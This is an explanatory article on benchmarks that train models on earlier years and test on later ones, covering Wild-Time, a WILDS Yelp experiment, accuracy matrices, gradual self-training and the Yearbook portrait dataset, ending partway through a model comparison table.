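# Benchmarks of Distribution Shift over Time: Training on Past Years and Testing on Later Ones

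## How a model is tested on data from later years

A temporal benchmark splits a dataset by date. The model trains on the data from before the cutoff, and its score is its accuracy on the data from after it. This resembles how models are used, since they learn from examples collected up to some date and then run on inputs that arrive later. Researchers usually shuffle the dataset instead, train on most of it and test on the rest, so both parts cover the same years.

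The two tests can give very different results. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which presents a suite of five datasets split by date, describes a model that estimated flu incidence from internet searches. The model worked remarkably well in 2008 but predicted double the actual incidence in 2013.

### What can change between two periods

Each period t, whether a month or a decade, has a joint distribution P_t(X, Y). X is the input, such as a photograph or a headline, and Y is the label the model has to predict. Temporal distribution shift is a change in this joint distribution between the period a model trained on and a later period. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

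P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, classifies distribution shifts by which factor changes and which stays the same.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), while P(Y | X) stays the same. A laptop photographed in 2004 looks different from one photographed in 2014, but both are computers. The shift can still lower accuracy, because a trained model only approximates P(Y | X), and the approximation is best for the kind of inputs the model was trained on.

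Label shift is a change in how common each label is, P(Y), while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, a newspaper runs more political stories in an election year, but they read much like those from the year before. Accuracy then changes even when the classifier stays the same. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) makes this point about several common metrics. If a program correctly classifies 95% of sports headlines and 75% of political ones, its accuracy is 85% when there are equal numbers of each. When four in five stories are political, its accuracy falls to 79%, even though its accuracy on each category is unchanged.

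Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, includes job titles, fashion and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness among its examples. Shoppers may call a dress fashionable in 2004 and dated in 2014, so the same photograph would get a different label.

These categories overlap. When more of the news is about politics, an ambiguous headline is more likely to be political, so label shift usually changes P(Y | X) as well. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) also remark in *Drift Happens* that the three rarely occur in isolation. The terminology is confusing too, because researchers who work on data streams use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), for instance,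 calls a change in P(Y | X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift".

### How years differ from hospitals and cameras

Much of the research on distribution shift concerns spatial domain shift, a change between data sources that have no natural order. For example, researchers train a model on tissue slides from some hospitals and test it on slides from another, or train it on photographs from some wildlife cameras and test it on photographs from new ones. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets, most of them of this kind, and Wild-Time borrows its formal setting from *WILDS*. Formally, time needs no separate treatment. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) uses a single index that can stand for clock time, a location or a computing node, and attaches a distribution to each value. These cases differ in how much one may assume about the index.

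Unlike hospitals, which can be listed in any order, time periods have a fixed order. A trend from 2004 to 2006 may continue into 2007, so a model that knows the dates could in principle extrapolate.

Change over time is often gradual, but not always. The data-stream literature distinguishes three kinds of drift. In abrupt drift, one distribution replaces another at once. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist while the new one's share grows. In incremental drift, a single distribution keeps changing. As an example of abrupt change, Koh and colleagues cite a hospital study in which a switch between two electronic record systems lowered a model's performance. Some changes recur, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as an example. For Wild-Time, Yao and colleagues deliberately left out sudden shifts and selected datasets on which performance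 falls gradually from one period to the next.

Data collected over time does not come with boundaries between domains. Unlike a hospital, which exists as a unit before anyone builds a dataset, a calendar year is a bin that someone chose for convenience, and the distribution may change in the middle of it or not at all. Yao and colleagues' definition allows P_t = P_{t−1}, so two neighbouring periods may have exactly the same distribution. Someone therefore has to decide which stretches of time count as domains before using a method that expects domain labels.

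The wildlife dataset in WILDS divides its 323 cameras at random between training and test, so there is little reason to expect either set to be harder. A test on future years can't divide the years at random, so its two sets may differ in difficulty. The test set contains all the late years, along with everything else that changed over time, such as image quality, who contributed data and what they chose to record.

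### Cutting a dataset at a date

Yao and colleagues treat the whole dataset as a mixture of T periods. Training and test data are two different weighted sums of the same ingredients:

P_train = a₁P₁ + a₂P₂ + … + a_T P_T

P_test = b₁P₁ + b₂P₂ + … + b_T P_T

Each weight is the share of the training or test data that comes from that period, so the a's sum to 1 and so do the b's. A time split at period s sets a_t to zero for every period after s and b_t to zero for every period up to and including s. With four periods of equal size and a cut after the second, P_train = ½P₁ + ½P₂ and P_test = ½P₃ + ½P₄. The same sums could describe data from four hospitals, since the order of the periods matters only in the rule that every training period comes before every test period.

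In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the training periods. Yao and colleagues hold out 10% of the examples from each training period, or 20% on their hospital data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on later periods. They report both the average over those periods and the score on the worst one. They either use one fixed cut between training and test periods, or make a series of cuts and test on the next few periods after each.

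### Reading an accuracy matrix

If researchers split the data at a single date, the test result depends on which date they choose. They can avoid that choice with an accuracy matrix, for which they train a model at every period and test each model on every period. In the matrix below, which uses invented numbers, each row is a model trained on all data up to the named period, and each column is a test on held-out data from one period.

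| Trained through | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 92 | 88 | 82 | 72 |
| Period 2 | 91 | 91 | 86 | 76 |
| Period 3 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 80 |
| Period 4 | 89 | 90 | 88 | 84 |

The diagonal (92, 91, 89, 84) gives the scores of models tested on the period they have just trained on, which average 89.0. The cells one step to the right of the diagonal (88, 86, 80) give the scores on the period directly after training, and their mean, 84.7, is the next-domain accuracy. Forward transfer, 80.7, is the mean of all six cells above the diagonal, which test older models on newer data. Backward transfer, 89.7, is the mean of the six cells below the diagonal and measures how well newer models still handle old data.

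A fixed cut after period 2 uses only the second row. ID accuracy is 91, the mean of 91 and 91. Accuracy in the later periods is 86 and 76, so average OOD accuracy is 81 and worst-period OOD accuracy is 76.

All of these measures except the two for the fixed cut come from Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*. They argue that the diagonal overstates how well a system will perform on future data, and they prefer next-domain accuracy. In one of their matrices, built from ten periods of Flickr photographs, the model trained on the first period scores 90% on that period and 82% on the tenth.

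Holzinger and Colletti train each model on all data up to its cutoff, as in the invented table, so later models have seen more examples as well as newer ones. If each model trains on a single period instead, the amounts of training data stay comparable, but every model is weaker than it could be.

### Why ID minus OOD is not the drift

In the second row, ID accuracy exceeds OOD accuracy by 10 points, but only part of that gap comes from the age of the training data. The diagonal shows that period 4 is also harder, since the model that has trained on period 4 scores only 84 there, while the period-2 model scores 91 on its own period. The period-2 model scores 76 on period 4, a drop of 15 points. Newer training data recovers 8 of those points, and this kind of model cannot recover the other 7. Over periods 3 and 4 together, up-to-date models average 86.5, so 5.5 points of the 10-point gap come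 from the age of the training data and 4.5 from the difficulty of the test.

Koh and colleagues make the same argument with wheat. Farmers in some regions plant more densely, and crowded wheat heads are harder to detect in a photograph. A detector would be less accurate in such a region than in a less densely planted one, even if it had been trained on photographs from there. They conclude that both accuracies in a comparison should be measured on the test distribution.

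The problem remains when scores are averaged over a whole matrix. Holzinger and Colletti subtract the mean of the cells above the diagonal from the mean of the diagonal and call the result decay. For the invented table, it is 89.0 − 80.7 = 8.3 points. But each period appears once on the diagonal, while period 4 appears three times in the cells above it and period 1 never does. Even if old models did exactly as well as new ones on every period, those six cells would average 86.8, and the decay would be 2.2 points.

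Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, use a ratio instead of a difference. They divide the accuracy of an old model on a later period by the accuracy of a model trained on that later period. In the invented table, the period-2 model on period 4 gets 76/84, or about 0.90. On a dataset of American school portraits, one of their models trained around 1970 has an ID accuracy near 99% and an OOD accuracy near 77%, yet its ratio, averaged over the following years, is about 90%. That implies up-to-date models would reach only 85% or 86% on the later portraits. Iovine and colleagues attribute the drop largely to harder data, which roughly fits these figures, since harder data would account for some 13 of the 22 points and old training data for the other 9.

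### Training a second model on the later period

One control is to train a second model on data from the later period and test both models on the same later examples. Because both models face the same test set, its difficulty cannot explain a difference between them. Koh and colleagues call this a test-to-test comparison. It requires many labelled examples from the later period, ideally as many as in the original training set, plus a separate test set. If the second model has less training data, it will be weaker, and the gap will look smaller than it is.

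Where later data are scarce, Koh and colleagues replace some of the original training examples with later ones, keeping the total about the same. This mixed-to-test comparison also uses the same test set, but it may understate the achievable accuracy because one model has to fit both periods. Ordinary in-distribution (ID) accuracy, measured on held-out data from the training periods, is the easiest of the three to obtain, but the only one that does not control for differences in difficulty between test sets. Yao and colleagues use it as the ID figure for Wild-Time.

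An experiment on Yelp reviews in the appendix to *WILDS* (2020) shows how much the choice matters. The task is to predict a review's star rating, from 1 to 5, from its text. Koh and colleagues took BERT, a language model already trained on general text, and trained it further on a million reviews from 2006 to 2013. They tested it on 20,000 reviews from 2014 to 2019. They also trained a second BERT model on reviews from 2014 to 2019 and tested it on the same 20,000 reviews. The yearly accuracies, in percent, come from that appendix, and the last column is the difference between the two models.

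| Test year | Trained on 2006–2013 | Trained on 2014–2019 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 75.8 | 75.2 | −0.6 |
| 2015 | 75.2 | 75.0 | −0.2 |
| 2016 | 73.9 | 76.4 | 2.5 |
| 2017 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 1.8 |
| 2018 | 76.7 | 79.6 | 2.9 |
| 2019 | 77.2 | 79.5 | 2.3 |

The model's accuracy averages 71.4% on the training years and 76.0% on the later ones, so ID minus OOD is −4.6 points. Later reviews seem easier to rate. Comparing only these two averages therefore hides the effect of old training data, which lowers accuracy by a little under 1.5 points on average when the test set is held fixed.

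For the first two years, the older model is level or slightly ahead, by less than the variation between repeated training runs. From 2016 on, it is behind every year. Koh and colleagues report the largest gap, in 2018, as 3.1 points, although the yearly figures give 2.9. They call the losses modest, which seems fair. In a parallel experiment on Amazon reviews, with training data from 2000 to 2013 and test data from 2014 to 2018, the differences were about one point in every year.

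The control does not distinguish changes in reviewers' language from changes in the mix of star ratings or the meaning of a given star, because the second model's training data would reflect all three. That model also trains on other reviews from the same years, probably including many of the same businesses, which may help it in ways that have little to do with drift in language.

Koh and colleagues left the Yelp and Amazon time splits out of the main benchmark because the drops in performance were small. Yao and colleagues admitted a dataset to Wild-Time only if the drop was substantial. The published benchmarks therefore use datasets chosen for their drops, and the drop on a typical dated dataset may well be smaller.

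### The training methods under comparison

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training. It pools all the training data and adjusts the model to minimize the average loss, a numerical penalty for wrong predictions. An example from 1935 counts as much as one from 1969, and training does not use the year of either. The BERT models in the Yelp experiment were trained this way.

Domain generalization means training a model on several domains so that it works on a new one from which it has no data. The methods typically add a term to the ERM loss that encourages the model to treat the training domains alike, in the hope that whatever holds across all of them will also hold in the new one. Researchers developed these methods largely for domains that are hospitals, cameras or image styles. To apply them to time, researchers treat each period as a domain.

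Continual learning updates one model on data that arrive in sequence, often with little or no access to earlier data. Many of its methods are designed to prevent its classic problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data erases what the model learned from old data. A method can help a model stay accurate on data from 2005 without helping it predict data from 2015, and vice versa.

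## Wild-Time: how the suite was built and how large its losses are

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built Wild-Time from five existing datasets in which every example has a date. The datasets provide six prediction tasks, two from the hospital dataset and one from each of the others.

| Task | What the model predicts | Training years | Test years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | A student's sex, from a school portrait | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 |
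| FMoW-Time | One of 62 types of building or land use, from a satellite image | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | Whether a patient returns to hospital within 15 days, from diagnosis and treatment codes | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | Whether a patient dies in hospital, from the same codes | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| HuffPost | One of 11 news categories, from a headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 |
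| arXiv | One of 172 subject categories, from a paper's title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 |

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) is a collection of satellite images from more than 200 countries. MIMIC-IV holds patient records from a hospital in Boston, HuffPost is a news site, and arXiv is a repository where researchers post papers. The datasets range from fewer than 40,000 portraits to about two million paper titles.

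### What a dataset needed to get in

Yao and colleagues required a substantial drop in performance and gradual change over time. They also required the changes to occur naturally, unlike those in benchmarks where researchers rotate or recolour images of digits.

Like *Wilds*, the suite requires a drop in performance on new data, because it is meant to help researchers develop methods that hold up over time. If ordinary training does as well on new data as on old, such methods have no drop to reduce. Gradual change matters because Yao and colleagues hope that a model can learn the trend in past shifts and extrapolate it.

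Yao and colleagues presented an earlier version of Wild-Time, with seven datasets, at a workshop. They later removed two, for reasons they give in their appendix.

In Drug-BA, the task was to predict how strongly a candidate drug binds to its target protein. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.72 for a model trained on data from all years, but 0.36 for one trained only on 2013 to 2016. This is a larger relative loss than on any task that stayed in the suite. However, Yao and colleagues excluded the dataset because performance fell suddenly in 2017 rather than gradually.

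The other was Precipitation, in which a model predicts one of nine levels of precipitation from 123 weather measurements. Its data covered about a year, split by month. A model trained on the earlier months scored 46.1% on the later ones, and a model trained on all months scored 47.6%. Yao and colleagues saw no clear gap and left Precipitation out.

The remaining datasets do not all change gradually either. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark contains some sudden shifts and that they had no good way to identify the causes. They also do not separate covariate shift from concept drift. They plot how common each label is in each period, and the mix changes over time in every dataset, so label shift may account for part of any loss.

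### Eval-Fix and Eval-Stream

Wild-Time has two test protocols. A(s, t) is the accuracy on period t of a model trained on data up to and including period s, and T is the number of periods.

Eval-Fix uses a single cut. The model trains on periods 1 to s, and its two scores are the mean and the minimum over all later periods:

average OOD = [A(s, s+1) + A(s, s+2) + … + A(s, T)] / (T − s)

worst OOD = min{A(s, s+1), A(s, s+2), …, A(s, T)}

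Eval-Stream repeats the test as the data arrive. After each period t, from the first to period T − K, the current model faces the next K periods:

average OOD at t = [A(t, t+1) + … + A(t, t+K)] / K

worst OOD at t = min{A(t, t+1), …, A(t, t+K)}

In an accuracy matrix, Eval-Fix uses the cells to the right of the diagonal in one row, while Eval-Stream uses the first K cells to the right of the diagonal in every row that has at least K. For the invented matrix in the previous section, with K = 2, Eval-Stream gives an average of 85 and a worst score of 82 after period 1. After period 2, the average is 81 and the worst score is 76. There is no result after period 3 because only one period follows it.

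Yao and colleagues set K to ten years for Yearbook, six for FMoW-Time and arXiv, and three for HuffPost. For the hospital data, K is a single three-year block, because privacy rules mean each admission date is given only as a three-year range. In Eval-Stream, the model receives a fixed number of updates in each period, for example 100 per year on Yearbook, starting from the previous period's weights, whereas ERM in Eval-Fix trains once on all the years before the cut.

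Yao and colleagues use Eval-Fix as the primary protocol because it is simple, though they consider Eval-Stream more realistic for some applications. They present the Eval-Stream results as curves, so the exact figures below all come from Eval-Fix.

### The losses under ordinary training

The table gives ERM's scores in percent, averaged over three training runs. The last two columns show the ID score minus each later-period score, calculated before rounding.

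| Task | ID | Average OOD | Worst OOD | Average drop | Worst drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 98.0 | 79.5 | 63.1 | 18.5 | 34.9 |
| FMoW-Time | 58.1 | 54.1 | 46.0 | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| MIMIC-Mortality (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 65.8 | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| HuffPost | 79.4 | 70.4 | 68.7 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| arXiv | 53.8 | 45.9 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 9.7 |

The mortality task uses AUC instead of accuracy because few patients die in hospital, and a model that predicted survival for everyone would have high accuracy. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so random guessing gives 50%.

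Some of these drops are much better established than others. On FMoW-Time, the later-period average has a standard deviation of only 0.25 points across runs, so even a 4-point loss is clear. On MIMIC-Mortality the standard deviation is 9.0 points, half the size of the drop, and on Yearbook it is 6.2, so three runs give only a rough estimate of either drop.

### Where the 20% comes from

In the abstract, Yao and colleagues report "an average performance drop of 20%" under both protocols. The obvious way to check this is to average the drops in the table:

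(18.5 + 4.0 + 11.7 + 18.0 + 9.0 + 7.8) / 6 = 11.5 points

If "20%" means a share of the original score, each drop has to be divided by its ID score first. Yearbook's 18.5 points out of 98.0, for instance, are 18.9%. The average is still well short of 20%:

(18.9 + 6.9 + 16.0 + 19.8 + 11.3 + 14.6) / 6 = 14.6%

The worst later period gives higher figures. In points, the average drop is 17.7. As a share of the ID score, it is:

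(35.6 + 20.8 + 18.5 + 27.6 + 13.5 + 18.0) / 6 = 22.3%

The two versions based on the worst period come closest to 20%, though neither matches it exactly. Using all thirteen training methods instead of ERM alone hardly changes the relative figures, which are then about 14% for the average and 22% for the worst period. The 20% headline may also partly reflect the suite's earlier set of seven datasets, for which the workshop abstract gives 21%. The 11.5-point figure is the better summary of the typical loss over the later years.

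Even that average combines tasks on which guessing earns very different scores, so the tasks are easier to compare one at a time. A model that guessed at random would score about 50% on Yearbook or in AUC, but under 1% on arXiv, which has 172 categories. Yearbook's 18.5-point drop is therefore well over a third of what the model had gained over guessing, whereas arXiv's 7.8-point drop is about 15%.

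### The control that trains on both periods

To check whether harder test examples explain these drops, Yao and colleagues trained a second ERM model on data from all periods and tested it on the original later examples. The table compares it with the model trained only on the earlier years.

| Task | Trained on earlier years | Trained on all years | Difference | ID minus OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
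| Yearbook | 79.5 | 94.6 | 15.1 | 18.5 |
| FMoW-Time | 54.1 | 57.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 61.3 | 57.2 | −4.1 | 11.7 |
| MIMIC-Mortality (AUC) | 72.9 | 91.0 | 18.1 | 18.0 |
| HuffPost | 70.4 | 78.1 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| arXiv | 45.9 | 52.1 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

For Yearbook, the table uses the ERM score from the main results. The appendix instead lists 82.0, which is the score for fine-tuning, a different method. Using that score would make the difference 12.6.

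On five of the six tasks, training on all years closes about four-fifths or more of the gap. This is good evidence that most of the loss on those tasks comes from the training data rather than harder test examples.

It may be somewhat too favourable, though, because the second model has more training data as well as newer data, whereas in the mixed-to-test comparison in *Wilds* the total stays about the same. The second model's training and test data may also overlap. Yao and colleagues say that the later test set contains every example from the later periods, and that the training portion of each period contains 80% or 90% of its examples. Unless they removed the overlap for this experiment, the second model was tested on many examples it had trained on. Training lasted at most a few passes through the data, which limits how much the model could memorize.

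On readmission, by contrast, the model that had trained on the later years did about 4 points worse on them than the model that had not. Yao and colleagues write that they see large gaps on all tasks, which is wrong for this one. The reversal could be noise, since runs of the older model had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, but the control does not support the idea that old training data causes the 11.7-point drop. Yao and colleagues dropped precipitation from the suite because this same comparison showed a gap of only 1.5 points, and by that standard they should have dropped readmission too.

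### Choosing data because models fail on it

Yao and colleagues also chose the cutoff dates by the size of the drop. For each dataset, they ran ERM on cuts that left between 40% and 80% on the training side, and kept the cut with the largest gap between average ID and average OOD accuracy. The drops in the suite are therefore the largest among several candidates, on datasets that already had to show a drop. Where scores vary by several points from run to run, as on Yearbook and MIMIC-Mortality, the largest gap is probably also partly due to luck.

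This does little harm to comparisons between two training methods, since both are evaluated on the same test data. If anything, it puts ERM at a slight disadvantage, because the split is the one where ERM's gap was widest.

Wild-Time can't be used to estimate how often models decay, or by how much on a typical dataset. That would require choosing timestamped datasets without looking at the scores and then reporting all of them, including those where performance changed little, such as precipitation and probably the Yelp reviews in *Wilds*. A company that wants to know how fast its own classifier will decay can learn from Wild-Time that losses of 10 or 20 points are possible, but not whether to expect them.

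### Older models and later uses

The scores also reflect the models used in 2022. Yao and colleagues trained a network with only four convolutional layers for Yearbook. For FMoW-Time, they used DenseNet-121, an image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. For headlines and titles, they used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

Wild-Time also compares a few different networks. On FMoW-Time, ERM's average OOD accuracy was 48.0% with the small image network ResNet-18 and 54.1% with DenseNet, a 6.1-point difference that is larger than the 4-point loss over time. On arXiv titles, three language models scored between 45.3% and 47.5%. The comparisons include only later-period scores, so they don't show whether a better network loses less accuracy over time or starts from a higher accuracy.

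*Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) tests a stronger model on Yearbook, DINOv2, which was pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. Error rates on future portraits include 13.8% with the smaller version and 12.5% with the larger, so the task is not trivial even after pretraining on that scale. The pretraining also makes the time split less strict, because recent images show what people looked like after the cutoff.

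Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly used only parts of the suite. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) covers Yearbook, FMoW, HuffPost and arXiv, as well as language modelling and news summarization, but leaves out the hospital records, which require credentials, a training course and a signed data use agreement. Iovine and colleagues used Yearbook and FMoW-Time in their work on separating drift from difficulty. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) fits a new final layer to Wild-Time's trained networks and uses only Yearbook, partly because trained models for the other datasets were not available.

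Yearbook appears in all of these studies, so much of the recent evidence on temporal shift depends on one set of school portraits, which has the largest average drop in the suite. The version of Yearbook also varies. Holzinger and Colletti use all 37,921 portraits from 1905 to 2013, whereas Wild-Time starts in 1930 because the earlier years have few examples.

Yao and colleagues corrected problems in the satellite dataset in January 2023 and renamed it from FMoW to FMoW-Time. The leaderboard on Wild-Time's website, *A benchmark for in-the-wild distribution shift over time*, has only entries from the original paper, so it still shows the old figures. It lists ERM at 52.0% on average, while the corrected result is 54.1%.

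## Yearbook: a century of school portraits

Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected the Yearbook portraits for *A Century of Portraits* to give historians a visual record that a computer could search, and the dataset only later became a benchmark. American high schools have long published yearbooks with a portrait of each graduating student. The pose and framing have changed little, but hair, clothes and expressions have changed a great deal.

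### From 949 yearbooks to 37,921 portraits

Ginosar and colleagues downloaded 949 yearbooks that libraries had scanned and put online. The books date from 1905 to 2013, come from 128 schools in 27 states, and contain 154,976 portraits of final-year students. The researchers picked out the portrait pages by hand and converted them to greyscale. They then used software to find and crop each face and estimate which way it faced. About three-quarters of the students were not facing the camera directly, and removing them left 37,921 portraits from 814 yearbooks. Finally, the researchers aligned the images so that eyes and mouths fell in roughly the same place.

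The labels also come from the photographs, so they record whether a student looked male or female. A classifier sorted the portraits by the pattern of edges in each image, and crowd workers decided the difficult cases. Labeling errors are probably more common in years when boys and girls wore similar hairstyles, which are also the years when the task would be hardest for a model.

Later portraits show a broader population as well as newer fashions. In the early 1900s, fewer than one in ten American 18-year-olds graduated from high school, but by the end of the 1960s almost half did. Until the middle of the century, high schools also left out most African Americans, especially in the South.

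Ginosar and colleagues first used the collection to study style. They averaged all the portraits from each decade into a single face, and they looked for women's styles that were distinctive of a single decade, such as the finger waves of the 1930s and the "winged" flip of the 1960s. They also measured smiles by the curve of the lips. Smiles grew quickly from the 1900s to the 1950s, shrank somewhat in the 1960s and then grew again. Women smiled more than men throughout.

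Finally, they trained a network to guess the year of a woman's portrait, from 1928 to 2010. It named the exact year 11.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% for random guessing, and half of its guesses were off by four years or less. For this experiment, they kept training and test portraits from the same school at least ten years apart, so that the network could not rely on traces of a particular photographer or scanner.

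Wild-Time has no such rule. It splits each year's portraits at random, so the held-out portraits used to measure ID accuracy mostly come from the same yearbooks as the training portraits, while those from later years always come from different yearbooks. The dataset has 814 yearbooks over 109 years, only seven or eight a year, so part of the gap between ID and OOD accuracy may come from new schools, photographers and scanners. The control that trains on all years does not remove this problem, because its training data include portraits from the test yearbooks.

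### The task in Wild-Time

Yao and colleagues shrank the portraits from 96 by 96 pixels to 32 by 32, to make the download smaller. The model receives these 1,024 grey values and predicts male or female. Leaving out the years before 1930 removed only 732 portraits, and 37,189 remain. (Their main text gives 33,431, which is the size of the training portions alone.)

With the cut after 1970, the listed sizes are 14,901 portraits for training, 1,677 for the ID test and 21,439 for the later test. Their sum exceeds the size of the whole dataset by 828, the number of portraits from 1970, so that year seems to be counted on both sides of the cut. With more than 40 test years, this overlap can't change the average much.

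### Carrying a model through the years between

Some earlier researchers had traced how cars and buildings changed over the decades, and others had trained models to date photographs, as the short survey in *What's in a Decade?* (2022) describes. In *Location Recognition Over Large Time Lags* (2014), Fernando, Tommasi and Tuytelaars used modern labelled images to recognize the places in old photographs. Domain adaptation, which adjusts a model with data from the new domain, improved their results. In *Does Evolution cause a Domain Shift?*, Rematas, Fernando and colleagues pointed out that research on domain shift had dealt with causes such as cameras and lighting, but not with changes in the design of objects. *CaMiT* (2025), a much larger dataset of this kind, has 787,000 labelled images of 190 car models from 2007 to 2023.

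Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) made early use of the school portraits for adaptation in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. They put the portraits in date order and used the first 2,000, from 1905 to 1935, as labelled training data. They used the next 14,000, from 1935 to 1969, without labels and tested on the 2,000 after that, from 1969 to 1973. A small convolutional network trained on the labelled portraits scored 98% on held-out portraits from the same years but only 75% on the test period.

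Their method, gradual self-training, moves the model forward one period at a time:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled portraits.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled portraits from the next period. These guesses are called pseudolabels.
3. Discard the 10% of portraits on which the classifier is least confident.
4. Train on the remaining portraits as if the pseudolabels were correct, which gives a new classifier.
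5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each later period, ending with the test period.

In the notation of *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), without the discarding step, the classifier for period t is

h_t = the f that minimizes Σ ℓ(f(x), h_{t−1}(x)), summed over the unlabelled inputs x from period t.

Here ℓ is the loss, and the previous classifier's output h_{t−1}(x) takes the place of the true label.

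Kumar and colleagues compared this with three alternatives.

| Method | Accuracy on 1969–1973 (%) |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the test period only | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled portraits pooled together | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8 |

The last two methods use the same portraits, so the 4.9-point difference comes from using them in order. Most people look enough like those in the previous period for the classifier to label them correctly. A jump from 1935 to 1969 produces many more wrong pseudolabels, and the new model learns them.

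Errors can still build up from step to step. Kumar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss that more than doubles with each step, and they construct cases in which the loss does grow exponentially. The method also depends on regularization, techniques that keep a network from fitting its training labels too closely. A classifier already agrees with all of its own pseudolabels, so without regularization, training on them does little to change it. In a separate run, gradual self-training scored 82.6% with regularization and 76.5% without.

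The success of gradual self-training also depends on the kind of drift. On images of digits that rotated a little further in each period, it reached 88% accuracy, while adapting directly to the final period reached 33%. Kumar and colleagues then replaced the intermediate periods with mixtures of nearly upright and strongly rotated digits, in which the share of rotated ones slowly grew. Accuracy was 33.5%, no better than direct adaptation. In data-stream terms, the method handled incremental drift but not gradual drift. Fashions probably change in both ways, since hair can get a little longer every year and a new haircut can spread from a few students to most of the class.

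Gradual self-training has an easier task than the methods in Wild-Time, because it has access to unlabelled portraits from the intermediate years and the test period. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between adaptation and domain generalization in *Enhancing Evolving Domain Generalization through Dynamic Latent Representations*. Gradual self-training suits someone who has this year's photographs without the labels, but it cannot prepare a model in 1970 for portraits that nobody has taken yet. The experiment's test period also ends in 1973, so it leaves out most of Wild-Time's test years.

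### Why accuracy recovers in the 1990s

Yao and colleagues found that a model trained on portraits through 1970 was more accurate on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. The loss in accuracy therefore does not depend only on how many years separate the test portraits from the training data.

One plausible reason is that older styles returned. A model trained on mid-century portraits might learn that short hair means a boy. It would then make errors on long-haired boys in the 1970s and early 1980s, and the rule would work again once boys cut their hair. The average accuracies can't confirm this, because they don't show which students the model got wrong.

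The portraits from around 1980 may also be harder for any model to classify. *Data Repository for Image(s)*, by Voth and Yanagizawa-Drott, uses more than 55 million yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2010 to measure, among other things, how much male and female appearance converged. Its example portraits from 1966 show uniform suits and ties, while those from 1986 are informal and varied. If the two sexes looked most alike around 1980, even a model trained on portraits from those years would make more mistakes.

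Some evidence for this second explanation comes from Holzinger and Colletti, who trained models on data through each year in the dataset. Their large convolutional network scored 97.1% on held-out portraits from 1944 when trained through 1944, but only 85.9% on portraits from 1978 when trained through 1978. The network trained through 1978 averaged 91.4% on the years after, and 18 of their 21 models did better on those later years than on 1978. Portraits from 1978 were therefore hard even for models trained on data through that year.

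Wild-Time's control is also evidence that some years are harder than others. The model trained on all years scores 78.6% in its worst later year, 16 points below its average. With so few yearbooks per year, an unusual school or a poor scan could cause a single bad year, but either is less likely to explain a difference between two six-year spans.

Both explanations could be true at once, but one could separate them by calculating Iovine and colleagues' ratio of old to up-to-date accuracy for each year. The ratio would stay level through the 1980s and 1990s if only difficulty changed, and would rise if old styles came back.

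### Twenty-one models on the same portraits

Holzinger and Colletti asked whether some kinds of network hold up better over time than others. For each of 104 years between 1905 and 2013, they trained on 70% of the portraits from that year and earlier. They tested on the other 30% and on every portrait from later years. They repeated the experiment five times.

They trained twelve networks on the portraits alone, with three sizes in each of four families. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) treats the image as a list of pixel values. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the image, so it can recognize a pattern wherever it appears. A residual network is a CNN with shortcuts between layers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and learns which of them to combine. The other nine models were encoders that other researchers had trained on large image collections.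 Holzinger and Colletti froze these encoders and trained only a final layer on the portraits.

The table shows eight of the 21. Same-year accuracy is the average accuracy on the last training year, and decay is same-year accuracy minus accuracy on later years. The last column, calculated from their results, divides decay by how far same-year accuracy exceeds 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

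| Model | Parameters | Same year | Later years | Decay | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, small | 98,000 | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| MLP, large | 2.1 million | 84.9 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 35% |
| CNN, small | 94,000 | 87.0 | 74.7 | 12.3 | 33% |
| CNN, large | 2.1 million | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| Residual network, large | 2.1 million | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 35% |
| ViT, large | 2.2 million | 68.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 44% |
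| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 49.5 million | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
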